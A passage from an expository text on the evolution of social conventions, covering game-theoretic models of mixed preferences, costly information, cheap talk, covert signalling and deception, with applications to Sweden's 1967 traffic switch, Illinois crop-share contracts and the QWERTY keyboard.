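If people deviate only towards their own favourite, nobody leaves the divided state, because everyone is already playing their favourite. In the first example above, the divided state would then last instead of *b*. Lim and Neary's participants started close to the divided state. In the first round of the game with 11 A's and 9 B's, an average of 9.5 A's and fewer than one B chose *a*. But every session later moved away from that state, so real deviations were not all towards people's own favourite.

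How people behave also depends on who meets whom. *Heterogeneity in Preferences and Behavior in Threshold Models* (2017) identifies a class of networks where, if the network is large enough, people who prefer different actions will nearly always end up behaving differently, however weak their preferences are.

### Paying to learn a stranger's group

In *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, Rozzi (2021) lets agents pay a price $c$ before a meeting to learn their partner's group. An agent who pays can play one action with A's and the other with B's. As in the example, agents choose best replies and occasionally make mistakes, now including mistakes about whether to pay.

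If the information is free, the game separates into three coordination problems: A's with A's, B's with B's, and A's with B's. Within each group, the favourite lasts. Between the groups, the outcome depends on the group sizes $N_A$ and $N_B$ and on $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, which are what each group earns from matching on the action it likes less. When payoffs are scaled so that each group's two matching payoffs have the same sum, and the population is large enough, *a* lasts between the groups if

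$$\pi_B N_A>\pi_A N_B,$$

and *b* lasts if the inequality is reversed.

To see why, suppose the groups match on *b*. If enough B's play *a* by mistake, the A's will take up *a*. This takes more mistakes when there are more B's and when the A's are fairly content with *b*. The same reasoning applies to *a* with the groups swapped.

The table applies this to the 12 A's and 8 B's.

| Preferences | Nobody can afford the information | Information is free |
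|---|---|---|
| A's mild (6 and 4), B's strong (9 and 1) | Everyone plays *b* | A's play *a* with each other and *b* with B's; B's always play *b* |
| Both strong (9 and 1) | A's always play *a* and B's always play *b* | A's always play *a*; B's play *b* with each other and *a* with A's |

Only the group that gives way needs the information. In the first row, free information lets the A's use their favourite among themselves, which raises their average payoff from 4 to about 5.2. In the second row, free information ends the failed meetings, which raises an A's average payoff from 5.2 to 9 and a B's from 3.3 to 3.9.

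Even a small price for the information can keep the second population divided. Of a B's 19 possible partners, 12 are A's, and each of them would give her a payoff of 1 if she knew to play *a*. The information is therefore worth 12/19 to her, or about 0.63 per meeting. It is worth less to an A, who would use it only with the 8 B's, so nobody in the divided population would pay more than about 0.63.

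But when a B plays *a* with an A, the A gains 9. At a price of 2, a B would refuse to pay for the information, even though her paying would bring the A's she meets an average of 5.7 per meeting. The A's would gain from paying for her, but Rozzi's model does not allow this.

Rozzi identifies the lasting state only for prices of information that are close to zero or so high that no one pays in any equilibrium. In both rows of the example, a price above 3.8 is high enough. At moderately low prices, the divided state cannot last, but Rozzi leaves open which of the other states does. Miscoordination therefore lasts only if information is expensive and the groups either care enough about their favourites or are close enough in size.

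The model also assumes that agents always know how many members of each group are playing each action. A newcomer who had to learn this too would benefit less from knowing a partner's group.

### When types become known only afterwards

In Rozzi's model, a person's group determines which action she likes. People can also differ in how much they want the same thing. *The Evolution of Conventions under Incomplete Information* (Jensen, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen, 2003) studies this in Chicken, a game like Hawk-Dove in which each player has one of two fixed roles, called row and column here.

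A player who chooses Hawk against Dove wins a prize. Row and column players each have a high type and a low type, which are equally common. The prize is worth $\alpha$ to a high-type row player and $1/\alpha$ to a low-type one, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. For column players, the values are $\beta$ and $1/\beta$. Two Hawks lose 1 each, and a Dove always gets 0.

The players learn by Young's method of sampling past games. Nobody knows an opponent's type before choosing, but everyone learns both players' types afterwards. Each type has a separate record, so a player can see what high-type and low-type opponents have done.

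Suppose $\alpha=\beta=5$. There are three conventions:

- Row players always choose Hawk and column players always choose Dove.
- Column players always choose Hawk and row players always choose Dove.
- In both roles, high types choose Hawk and low types choose Dove.

Under the third convention, half of all opponents choose Hawk. A high type expects $\tfrac12\times5-\tfrac12=2$ from Hawk, more than the 0 she would get from Dove. A low type expects $\tfrac12\times0.2-\tfrac12=-0.4$ from Hawk, so he chooses Dove.

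This convention wastes half of all meetings. In a quarter, two high types fight, and in another quarter, two low types leave the prize unclaimed. The average payoff is 1, compared with 1.3 under either of the other conventions, where every prize goes to someone and nobody fights.

Yet only the wasteful convention lasts. Suppose that row players always choose Hawk and that each player samples 30 past moves by each type of opponent. If ten low-type row players choose Dove by mistake, a high-type column player who samples all ten will do at least as well with Hawk as with Dove. These ten mistakes can move the population to the wasteful convention, while leaving it takes 20 mistakes. If the prize were worth only 2 to high types and 1/2 to low types, these numbers would be reversed, and the conventions based on roles would last.

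With large samples and long enough records, the general condition for the third convention to last is

$$(\alpha-1)(\beta-1)>4.$$

The reason is much the same as for the divided state in Neary's game. When the stakes differ a lot between types, a high type is easily tempted to fight for the prize and a low type is easily persuaded to give it up. A convention in which high types fight and low types yield is therefore hard to dislodge. Visible roles such as owner and intruder can prevent fights when the stakes are known, but they can fail to do so when the stakes are private.

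The result relies on types becoming known after each game. If players saw only actions, a chance run of high-type opponents could look like a change in behaviour, and the population could drift away from a convention without anyone making a mistake. Jensen and colleagues argue that in a large population, nobody has a reason to hide their type once the game is over. But some encounters never reveal it, as when two bilinguals both hide that they speak Basque and part without learning that the other speaks it too.

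### Choosing partners without knowing their type

People can often avoid those who behave differently. In Oechssler's model, moving between towns led everyone to the better convention. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2015), in *Social Coordination with Locally Observable Types*, show that moving may not have this effect when people care about a partner's type but cannot see it in advance.

The agents play a stag hunt, and all agree that it would be best if everyone hunted stag. There are two types of agent, and an agent loses $d$ whenever its partner is of the other type. Each agent chooses an action and a limited number of partners, and loses a small amount of payoff for each partner. It can see what everyone is doing, but it learns another agent's type only after taking that agent as a partner. Agents choose the best reply given what they know, with rare mistakes.

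If every payoff in the earlier stag hunt is raised by 1, hunting stag together pays 5 and hunting hare together pays 3. The population then ends up hunting stag if $d$ is less than 2, because even a stag hunter whose partners are all of the wrong type earns $5-d$ from each, more than the 3 from hunting hare together. A few stag hunters are therefore enough to attract everyone else. If each agent can have three partners, three mistakes are enough to start the move to Stag, but it takes at least 11 mistakes to leave it.

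If $d$ is large, one type ends up hunting stag and the other hare. Bilancini and Boncinelli's analysis of this case applies when $d$ is above about 10, with 50 agents of each type. Each agent's action then shows its type, so an agent who needs a new partner can choose one safely. In any other lasting state, some agent who mistakenly changes action and loses its partners cannot safely go back, because the agents taking its old action include members of the other type. A series of such single mistakes leads to the state in which the types are sorted by action, which takes more than one mistake to leave.

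Type still matters after members of different types stop meeting. In the sorted state, each hare hunter gets 3 from a partner instead of 5, but everyone who hunts stag is of the other type. Either type can end up with the worse convention, and in a large population the types' relative sizes do not determine which one does. Two groups with different customs may therefore agree about which custom is better.

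For values of $d$ between 2 and about 10, neither result determines what happens in this example. If agents slightly dislike mixed meetings, they gradually replace partners of the other type, so the groups separate socially but keep the same convention. The groups adopt different conventions only if the dislike is strong.

### When private preferences drift

So far, each agent's preferences have been fixed. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, tested whether a convention survives after its followers have privately stopped liking it. They put 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, in 24 groups of 12, and each group played two games of 20 periods.

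In every period, each person chose X or Y and then saw how many people had chosen each. At first, everyone preferred X. In half the groups, one person's preference switched permanently to Y in each period from the second onwards. In the others, such a switch occurred with a probability of 75% per period. Participants knew the rule, but each person's preference was private.

A person who chose their preferred action earned \$9 multiplied by the share of the group choosing the same action. For the other action, the multiplier was \$3 in half of the groups and \$6.43 in the rest. With the higher multiplier, people lose less by going against their own preference, so the pressure to conform is greater.

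If everyone chooses X, nobody gains by switching alone, even after all 12 prefer Y. A lone switcher would earn \$0.75, while the others would earn nearly \$6 in the high-pressure groups. Agents who chose the best reply would therefore never leave X. People who prefer Y could do better by switching together, but only if at least four switch under low pressure or at least six under high pressure.

| | Low pressure, fixed schedule | Low pressure, random | High pressure, fixed schedule | High pressure, random |
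|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices against own preference | 9% | 11% | 24% | 31% |
| Periods until a quarter chose Y | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Further periods until all chose Y | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Groups that never changed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The two middle rows cover the second game and leave out the groups that never changed. Higher pressure delayed the change but made it faster once it began. Among the groups that did change, the later start is statistically clear only for those on a fixed schedule.

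Two high-pressure groups almost always chose X throughout both games. Once everyone preferred Y, each member earned about \$6.43 per period, when they could all have earned \$9.

In the other groups too, the old convention persisted after support for it had fallen. Under low pressure, on average, half of the group already preferred Y by the time a quarter chose it. To match the group, people whose preferences changed early tended to wait before switching to Y, while those whose preferences changed late often switched before they preferred it.

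The experiment shows that groups can escape a convention that no individual gains by leaving, but Duffy and Lafky acknowledge that their design reveals little about how groups do this. Some participants may have switched early in the hope that others would follow, as some did in Lim and Neary's experiment.

Uncertainty about other people's preferences made little difference. Groups with random changes took longer to leave X, but only because their preferences changed more slowly. When the same number of people preferred Y, these groups switched as readily as the others. This uncertainty was easy to handle, however, because participants knew the probability of a change and could estimate how many people preferred Y.

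Duffy and Lafky contrast this with an experiment by David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy, in which participants did not know that preferences would shift midway. Bad conventions were more likely to persist in that experiment when participants were unsure what others preferred and had strong incentives to match others' choices. In an experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, participants met in pairs and learned only what happened in their own pair. Duffy and Lafky report that these groups got stuck on a convention they no longer liked more often than the groups in their own study. The payoffs also differed between the two experiments, so what participants could see may not explain the result.

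## Signals sent before play: handshakes, cheap talk and disguise

Rozzi's agents give up some payoff to learn which group a stranger belongs to, but strangers can also tell each other things before they act. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and commits nobody to anything. Adding such messages to a game leaves all its old equilibria in place, because agents can ignore them. If everyone does, senders gain nothing by choosing one message over another, so the messages can remain meaningless and nobody has a reason to react to them. But messages can still make a stable convention open to invasion.

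### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson imagined a mutant that sends a costless signal and looks for the same signal in others. He illustrated the argument with a simple coordination game, but it also works in the stag hunt.

Suppose everyone hunts hare and nobody makes a sound beforehand. A few newcomers arrive who whistle before each hunt. They hunt stag with anyone who whistles back and hare with anyone who doesn't.

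1. When a newcomer meets an incumbent, both hunt hare and earn 2, which is what incumbents earn with each other.
2. When two newcomers meet, both hunt stag and earn 4.
3. If newcomers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, they earn $2(1-\varepsilon)+4\varepsilon=2+2\varepsilon$ on average, while incumbents earn 2.

The newcomers do better however few they are, so if people copy success, whistling spreads until everyone hunts stag. All-Hare could withstand any invasion by less than two thirds of the population without the signal, but the signal lowers this invasion barrier to zero. In the earlier group of 30 hunters, leaving Hare took 21 simultaneous mistakes, but two whistlers are enough to start this invasion. A signal can't spread hare hunting in the same way, because newcomers who used one to hunt hare together among stag hunters would earn less than everyone else.

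### Imitators

A signal that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff is easy to copy. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a defector earns 3 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. Players who whistle before play and cooperate only with other whistlers can invade a population of defectors. But a defector who learns to whistle earns 3 from each of them, so whistling defectors spread until everyone whistles and defects. Robson concluded that a handshake can produce cooperation in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma only temporarily.

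Imitation is less tempting in the stag hunt, because a whistler who hunts hare earns 3 from a newcomer, while newcomers earn 4 from each other. Imitators are a problem mainly if they are there before the newcomers arrive. This can happen because whistling doesn't change anyone's payoff in an all-Hare population, so the habit can spread there by drift.

Let $h$ be the share of the population who are newcomers, who use the whistle to hunt stag, and $m$ the share who whistle but always hunt hare. The newcomers earn $2+2h-2m$ on average and the whistling hare hunters earn $2+h$, so the newcomers do better only if $h$ is more than twice $m$. The tipping point is again two thirds, but of the people who whistle rather than of the whole population. If 5% of the population already whistles out of habit and always hunts hare, the newcomers need to make up more than 10%.

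### When every signal is in use

Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied games in which both players always earn the same payoff. In one such game, each agent earns 2 if both play T, 1 if both play B, and nothing if their choices differ. He proved that a population that leaves any message unused can belong to an evolutionarily stable set of strategies only if it already earns the maximum payoff.

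Such a population can resist newcomers who send an unused message if its members would respond badly to it, but that response can drift away. Suppose everyone normally plays B, but a quarter of the incumbents would respond to the unused message with T. A newcomer who sent it would earn an average of 3/4 from incumbents by playing B and 1/2 by playing T, both less than the usual 1. Since nobody sends the message, selection does not maintain this response. Once it has drifted away, a handshake succeeds.

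The argument fails if every message is in use. Suppose there are two messages and half of the population sends each. Agents play B with anyone who sent the same message and T with anyone who sent the other, and they earn 1.5 on average. A newcomer has no unused message to send. If he sends the first message and plays T with others who send it, he earns nothing against half the population. Schlag showed that this arrangement is evolutionarily stable.

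With $n$ messages, the corresponding population earns $2-1/n$, so the loss is small when $n$ is large. But this holds only for games with two actions. Suppose agents could earn 10 each by matching on a third action that nobody uses. A population that plays B with senders of the same message and T with everyone else is still evolutionarily stable, and it earns less than 2 however many messages there are.

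Robson's newcomers avoid this problem because they always bring a signal that nobody else has. Schlag objects that if this were always possible, the number of types could grow without limit in some games. Heller and Mohlin mention two other solutions. Kim and Sobel rely on stochastic stability, and Wärneryd assumes that complex strategies are costly.

Signals can also affect which convention a population reaches, even if they carry no information once it gets there. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, found that the basins of attraction in stag hunts change greatly in size when players can send signals that have no direct effect on payoffs. The signals carry information while the population is still changing, which can be enough to send it to a different convention.

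### Telling a stranger which convention one prefers

Newcomers with a secret handshake agree on which convention is better. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Yuval Heller and Christoph Kuzmics extend the idea to people whose preferences differ and are private.

In one of their examples, two pedestrians meet face to face. Each has a type $u$ between 0 and 1, which only she knows. She earns $u$ if both go right, $1-u$ if both go left, and nothing if they collide, so she prefers right if $u$ is above 1/2. Before moving, both send a message at the same time.

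Without messages, a population can settle into a state where people with $u$ below some threshold go left, the rest go right, and many pairs collide. This state can be stable if strong preferences are common enough. With messages, the game has many equilibria, and Heller and Kuzmics narrow them down by asking which would survive if people could keep talking. An equilibrium is *communication-proof* if, after any messages sent in equilibrium, the pair cannot switch to another equilibrium, with or without more talk, that is at least as good for every type who might have sent those messages and better for some. This definition adapts the secret handshake to people who already know their own preferences and would not join in a switch that made them worse off.

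They prove that an equilibrium is communication-proof exactly when:

- the pair never fails to coordinate;
- two people who prefer the same side take that side;
- messages reveal which side a person prefers, but not how strongly.

These equilibria differ only in what people do when they disagree. Under the strategy that Heller and Kuzmics call $\sigma_L$, they both go left, and under $\sigma_R$ they both go right. Under $\sigma_C$, they use their messages to toss a fair coin. Each person adds a random 0 or 1 to her message, and both go left if the digits differ and right if the digits match. Neither can change the odds as long as the other chooses her digit at random.

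Suppose there are four equally common types: 0.1, just under 0.5, just over 0.5, and 0.9. If everyone always goes left, people earn about 0.5 on average. If they don't talk and each goes to her preferred side, they earn 0.35. Under any communication-proof equilibrium, they earn 0.6.

Pairs could earn more by going to the side preferred by whichever person cared more, but then everyone would exaggerate. Someone with a type of 0.6 would claim to be a 1. If pairs always coordinate, a message can only change how likely they are to go left. Everyone who prefers left wants to make that as likely as possible, so people with mild preferences send the same messages as people with strong ones.

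In this game, people can credibly show that they care a lot only by risking a collision. Heller and Kuzmics construct an equilibrium for the four types in which two people with strong and opposite preferences collide about a third of the time. This risk stops people with mild preferences from exaggerating, and the average payoff rises to about 0.63. But the equilibrium is not communication-proof, because once two people learn that they both care a lot and disagree, both would rather toss a coin than risk colliding.

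The strategies $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_R$ are neutrally stable, and they are evolutionarily stable if only two messages exist. With more messages, they are only neutrally stable, because mutants can react differently to unused messages without lowering their payoff. Under either strategy, naming the side one prefers is never worse than sending another message, given how people react to messages. The results don't depend on how common each type is. Going left after a disagreement is itself a convention, since going right would work equally well.

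The result has an exception when some people prefer one convention but find the other safer, as in a stag hunt. Equilibria in which these people sometimes fail to coordinate can then be communication-proof.

Heller and Kuzmics support their theory with casual observation. Pedestrians use glances and small movements to show which way they want to go, and they seldom collide. In US radio spectrum auctions in 1997, firms used the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. Both cases fit the theory, but neither tests whether people hide how much they care.

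### Why provable information tends to come out

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people will reveal private information if they can prove it. Suppose sellers have goods whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each can show buyers a certificate of quality for free. Buyers pay what they expect the good to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 50, so sellers with quality above 50 show their certificates. The remaining goods are worth 25 on average, so sellers above 25 do the same. This continues until the only seller left is the worst one, who gains nothing by revealing.

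The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that sellers cannot forge certificates. It also assumes that buyers know every seller has a certificate and draw the right conclusion from silence, and that every seller wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible.

If disclosing quality costs money, the process stops partway. Suppose showing a certificate costs 10. A seller with quality 20 keeps 10 after paying. She would also get 10 by staying silent, because goods with quality between 0 and 20 are worth 10 on average. Sellers with quality below 20 therefore stay silent.

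Bilinguals in the hide-or-reveal game can prove their type, since a monolingual cannot fake a conversation in Basque. Some stay silent because revealing to a monolingual lowers their payoff. If it did not, every bilingual would reveal at equilibrium. This loss has a different effect here than in the market, where silence becomes worse for the remaining sellers as more reveal, because buyers expect less of them. In the language game, hiding becomes better for the remaining bilinguals as more reveal.

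The pedestrians have the opposite problem. Their messages are free, but a pedestrian cannot prove how much she cares about which side they use, so others cannot tell whether her preference is strong. She cannot prove which side she prefers either, but she reveals it truthfully because lying could only make that side less likely to be chosen.

### Signals that only some people notice

Information that attracts one listener may put off another. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models people who respond by using covert signals, which their intended audience understands and others miss. Many jokes work this way, as did George W. Bush's remarks against the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Many evangelical conservatives understood his remarks as a promise to oppose the court's later ruling on abortion, while most other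 people heard nothing unusual.

In the model, a share $s$ of the population is similar to any given person. An overt signal reaches a share $R$ of everyone and shows them whether the sender is similar. A covert signal reaches a smaller share $r$ of similar people, and dissimilar people don't notice it. Anyone who notices a signal likes the sender if the two are similar and dislikes the sender if they aren't. Of those who notice nothing, a share $\alpha$ dislike the sender by default and the rest stay neutral.

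Sometimes people can then choose their partners, and they earn more with similar ones. At other times they have to work with whoever is there, and being disliked lowers their payoff.

An overt signaller is disliked by $R(1-s)+\alpha(1-R)$ of the population, and a covert one by $\alpha(1-rs)$. The covert signaller attracts less dislike if

$$\alpha<\frac{1-s}{1-rs/R}.$$

If 10% of people are similar and covert signals reach a quarter as many of them as overt signals do, this holds unless more than 92% of people dislike by default. If 80% are similar, the threshold falls to 25%. People who dislike by default take silence as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom's buyers do. If everyone did this, nobody would gain by concealing anything.

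The default attitude towards strangers also evolves. When people have to work together, mutual dislike harms both of them, so neutrality is the better default. When people can choose partners, disliking by default helps them avoid dissimilar ones, and overt signals help them find similar ones. Concealment therefore does better when people often have to work with whoever is there, being disliked is very harmful, and few people are similar. It also does better when covert signals are easy to miss, because people can then infer little from not noticing one.

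Overt signals win when people are good at choosing their partners. In one of Smaldino and colleagues' examples, 10% of people are similar and the two kinds of interaction matter equally. Covert signals take over if one person's dislike reduces the odds of a pair forming by 10%, but overt signals take over if it reduces them by 40%. In some intermediate cases, both kinds of signal last. If similar people are common enough, overt signals win even when being disliked is very harmful.

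van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, tested the theory on 481 politically engaged Americans. Participants chose political tweets to share with an audience of ten. They earned a cent for each like and lost half a cent or a cent for each dislike. Covert tweets attracted fewer dislikes from the other side than overt ones did, but also fewer likes from the sender's own side. With the response rates in the experiment, covert tweets pay better once the other side makes up more than 40% of the audience if a dislike costs a cent, or 57% if it costs half a cent.

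As the number of opponents in the audience rose from one to nine, participants shared about 0.7 more covert tweets per round, controlling for the total number of tweets they shared. That total fell by more than five. The theory predicted the increase in covert tweets, but participants responded more strongly by sharing less, and the model doesn't let agents stay silent. The cost of a dislike had no clear effect, though it differed by at most 20 cents between the two conditions. Participants also didn't become more covert when the outgroup consisted of more radical or more moderate members of their own side.

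Outsiders can learn to recognise covert signals, as they did with the anti-Biden slogan "Let's go Brandon". *Dynamics of covert signaling* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2024) models what happens when outsiders have a reason to learn them. Signals can become permanent conventions, new ones can keep replacing those that outsiders have learned, or informative signals may never emerge, depending on how likely and how harmful detection is.

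### When the ability to deceive evolves

Preferences can act as a signal. If others can see that a person wants to cooperate and will punish defectors, they have a reason to cooperate with her. But they would have the same reason to cooperate with a defector who could fake those preferences. Heller and Mohlin therefore model preferences as evolving together with the ability to deceive.

Each agent in their model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from the agent's payoff. When two agents meet, the one with the higher level may deceive the other, in which case she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If neither deceives the other, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Types spread according to their actual payoffs, which may differ from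 what they prefer.

For almost all games, only outcomes that maximise the players' total payoff can be stable. This is because, if agents of some type do badly with each other, a mutant can behave as they do towards everyone else but reach a better outcome with its own kind. This is another secret handshake, with the mutant's preferences as the signal.

In games where players can punish each other, such an outcome is stable if and only if the most that a player could gain by deviating alone is less than the *effective cost of deception*. This is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of a level's extra cost divided by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level.

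In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose the only higher level costs 0.3 and deceives the lowest level half the time. The effective cost is then 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so neither cooperation nor anything else is stable. If the higher level costs 0.6 instead, the effective cost is 1.2, which exceeds the gain, and cooperation is stable. Everyone then stays at the lowest level and nobody deceives anyone. In the stag hunt, all-Stag is stable however little deception costs, because no player gains by deviating alone.

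These results depend on agents at the same level seeing each other's preferences perfectly. That assumption might be reasonable for programs that can read each other's code, but two equally clever strangers usually cannot tell what the other wants. In earlier models, which preferences evolve depends heavily on how well agents can observe them.

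## Conventions outside language: roads, contracts, standards and customs

The coordination models predict that a population keeps one convention for a long time and that any switch to another happens quickly. Many practices outside language have followed this pattern, but that alone does not show that the models explain them, because a law or a shared circumstance can also make everyone in one place behave alike.

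### When the models apply

A practice fits the models of coordination if four conditions hold:

1. People interact repeatedly with changing partners from a large group.
2. An action pays each person more when more of the others take it.
3. At least two actions could each last as the general practice.
4. People change by copying others or adapting to them, not because an authority tells them to.

Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, works from nearly the same list. He also assumes that people respond to what they have recently seen and do not try to steer the group. This is reasonable in a large population, where one person can hardly affect what everyone does. But in a village, a religious leader or an elder may be able to start a new custom, though they also have a lot to lose if they fail.

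### The rule of the road

Roads met all four conditions when traffic was horse-drawn. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, drivers often sat on the left rear horse so that their right hand could control the team, and from that position it made sense to keep right. Habits differed elsewhere. When cars arrived, their drivers tended to follow the local law for horse-drawn traffic, so a custom could continue after the reason for it was gone.

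Sweden later changed sides by decree. It had required traffic to keep left since 1734, while its neighbours drove on the right. Roesel (2017) points out in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* that almost all Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left before the switch. That suits driving on the right, but on the left it gives the driver a worse view of oncoming traffic. Roesel told Popular Science that the mismatch raised the risk by about a third, and that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected the change, but Parliament approved it in 1963.

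Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. At 4:50 that morning, every driver on the road had to stop, cross to the right-hand side and wait ten minutes before driving on. The country had 157 reported accidents that day, far fewer than usual.

Swedish drivers could hardly have switched from left to right one by one. Suppose each driver gets a payoff of 2 when everyone keeps right, 1 when everyone keeps left, and −100 on meeting someone on the wrong side. The gains from matching are then 102 on the right and 101 on the left, so keeping right becomes the better choice only once more than 101/203 of drivers, just under half, already do it. The right's advantage barely lowers this tipping point because a crash is so much worse than either convention. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, mentions a religious party in Pakistan, where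 people drive on the left, that told the pious to drive on the right. The party withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

The Swedish law worked because it gave every driver a reason to expect the others to switch at the same minute. The model explains why something like this was necessary, but it could not have predicted the year of the switch or parliament's decision to overrule the voters.

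The pattern of left-hand driving in Europe also fits the model. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* lists the European countries that still drove on the left after Sweden's switch: Great Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland. All are islands, where few drivers cross a border onto roads with the opposite rule. Iceland nevertheless switched to the right in 1968.

### Crop shares in Illinois

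In a crop-sharing contract, a tenant farms someone else's land in return for a fixed share of the harvest. Standard theory usually predicts a smaller share for tenants on better land, since a smaller part of a bigger crop is enough to keep them from taking other work. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) tests this prediction against a 1995 survey of Illinois farms, in which 935 of the 1,704 replies described share contracts.

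Almost all of these contracts used one of three shares. In the north of the state, where the soil is better on average, tenants got half the crop on 94.8% of 781 farms. On 142 farms in the south, 53.5% of tenants got two thirds, 31.0% got three fifths and 14.0% got half.

The theory is consistent with the regional difference but not with the uniformity within each region. The best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, yet in the northern county of Tazewell almost every tenant gets half the crop. Most southern tenants also get a larger share than northern tenants on equally good soil. Wages are lower in the south, so better-paid alternatives cannot explain the larger share.

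Young and Burke considered whether landlords and tenants might offset the uniform shares in other ways. They could adjust other terms of the contract, but of the 757 tenants who took half the corn, 717 also paid for exactly half the fertiliser. If better farmers moved to better land, yields would rise faster with soil quality than expected from test plots, but they did not. Burke and Young's companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, finds that tenants' net returns rise sharply with soil quality. If custom gives a tenant half and his field yields \$40 more per acre than the one next door, he earns \$20 more per acre for the same work.

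In their model, a landlord whose farm produces $s_i$ per acre and who gives the tenant a share $x_i$ keeps $(1-x_i)s_i$. The tenant refuses if $x_is_i$ is less than he could earn elsewhere. The landlord also gains $\gamma$ for each of the $n_i$ neighbouring farms with the same contract, so his payoff is

$$(1-x_i)s_i+\gamma n_i .$$

From time to time each farm renegotiates. The landlord usually offers the acceptable contract with the highest payoff, and he offers another one less often the more it would cost him. The long-run probability of a pattern of contracts $x$ is then proportional to

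$$e^{\beta[r(x)+\gamma c(x)]},$$

where $r$ is the total income of all landlords, $c$ is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract, and $\beta$ measures how closely landlords follow their payoffs. The most likely pattern is the one with the highest $r+\gamma c$.

Young and Burke illustrate this with an imaginary state. Farms in the north produce 85 per acre on good soil and 70 on bad, while farms in the south produce 70 and 60. Good and bad soil are mixed together in each region. Tenants can earn 32 elsewhere, and shares come in steps of 10%. If $\gamma$ is zero, tenants get 40% where the land produces 85, 50% where it produces 70 and 60% where it produces 60.

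Now suppose $\gamma$ is 3 and each farm has eight neighbours. A northern landlord with the best soil, whose neighbours all give half, could keep 8.5 more by cutting the tenant's share to 40%. But he would lose 24 by no longer matching them, so he gives half too.

A single custom for the whole state would have to give tenants 60%, or those on the worst soil would leave. If the north gives 50%, each northern landlord keeps 7 or 8.5 more, and only neighbours on opposite sides of the regional border use different shares. In simulations with 200 farms, the north therefore settled on 50% and the south on 60%. Raising $\gamma$ to 8 made each region more uniform but did not merge them. Tenants on the middling soil get different shares in the two regions, as they do in Illinois.

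The model explains the regional patches better than it explains the round shares, which come from assuming either that landlords choose from a short list or that simple fractions have extra appeal. The survey recorded only each farm's county, so Young and Burke could not measure how much neighbours influence each other. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck have argued instead that nearly uniform shares are the best way to give tenants good incentives when farming takes several inputs.

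Young concedes that an unobserved common cause is hard to rule out, but thinks it would be a strange coincidence if one justified exactly these fractions. It is also unclear whether the second condition holds. Drivers gain by matching the cars they meet, but a landlord does business with his tenant, not his neighbours. He gains by matching his neighbours only if people judge an offer by what is usual nearby. Experiments on bargaining make this plausible, but nobody has shown it for these farms.

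Other fees cluster in the same way. Hedge funds long charged 20% of profits whatever their size. In a Wisconsin survey, lawyers working for a share of the winnings took one third in about 60% of cases.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Technical standards often involve two roles. A typist does best to learn the keyboard layout most machines have, and an employer does best to buy machines with the layout most typists know.

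*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the QWERTY keyboard layout became the standard by accident. Christopher Latham Sholes had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival machines without typebars offered the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

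When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers based it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists could not easily learn a new layout, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but once the urn holds hundreds of balls, a single draw barely changes the chances. In this simple version the colours can settle at any mixture. If the more common colour has a large enough extra advantage in each draw, one colour's share approaches 100%, but nobody can know in advance which.

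In the models with rare mistakes, agents keep reconsidering their choices, so the starting point gradually stops mattering. In the urn model, every draw is permanent, which is closer to the case of a typist who learns one keyboard layout and keeps it for life.

David also claimed that the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in the 1930s. According to David, their extra output repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported increase at about 74%. It also notes that Dvorak was then a Navy commander assigned to find ways to speed up production, so the test was hardly independent. The federal government ran its own trial in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

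Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and the early competition between layouts and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In three ergonomic studies they cite, Dvorak was faster by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that their interpretation of lock-in is misleading, which is a separate question from typing speed.

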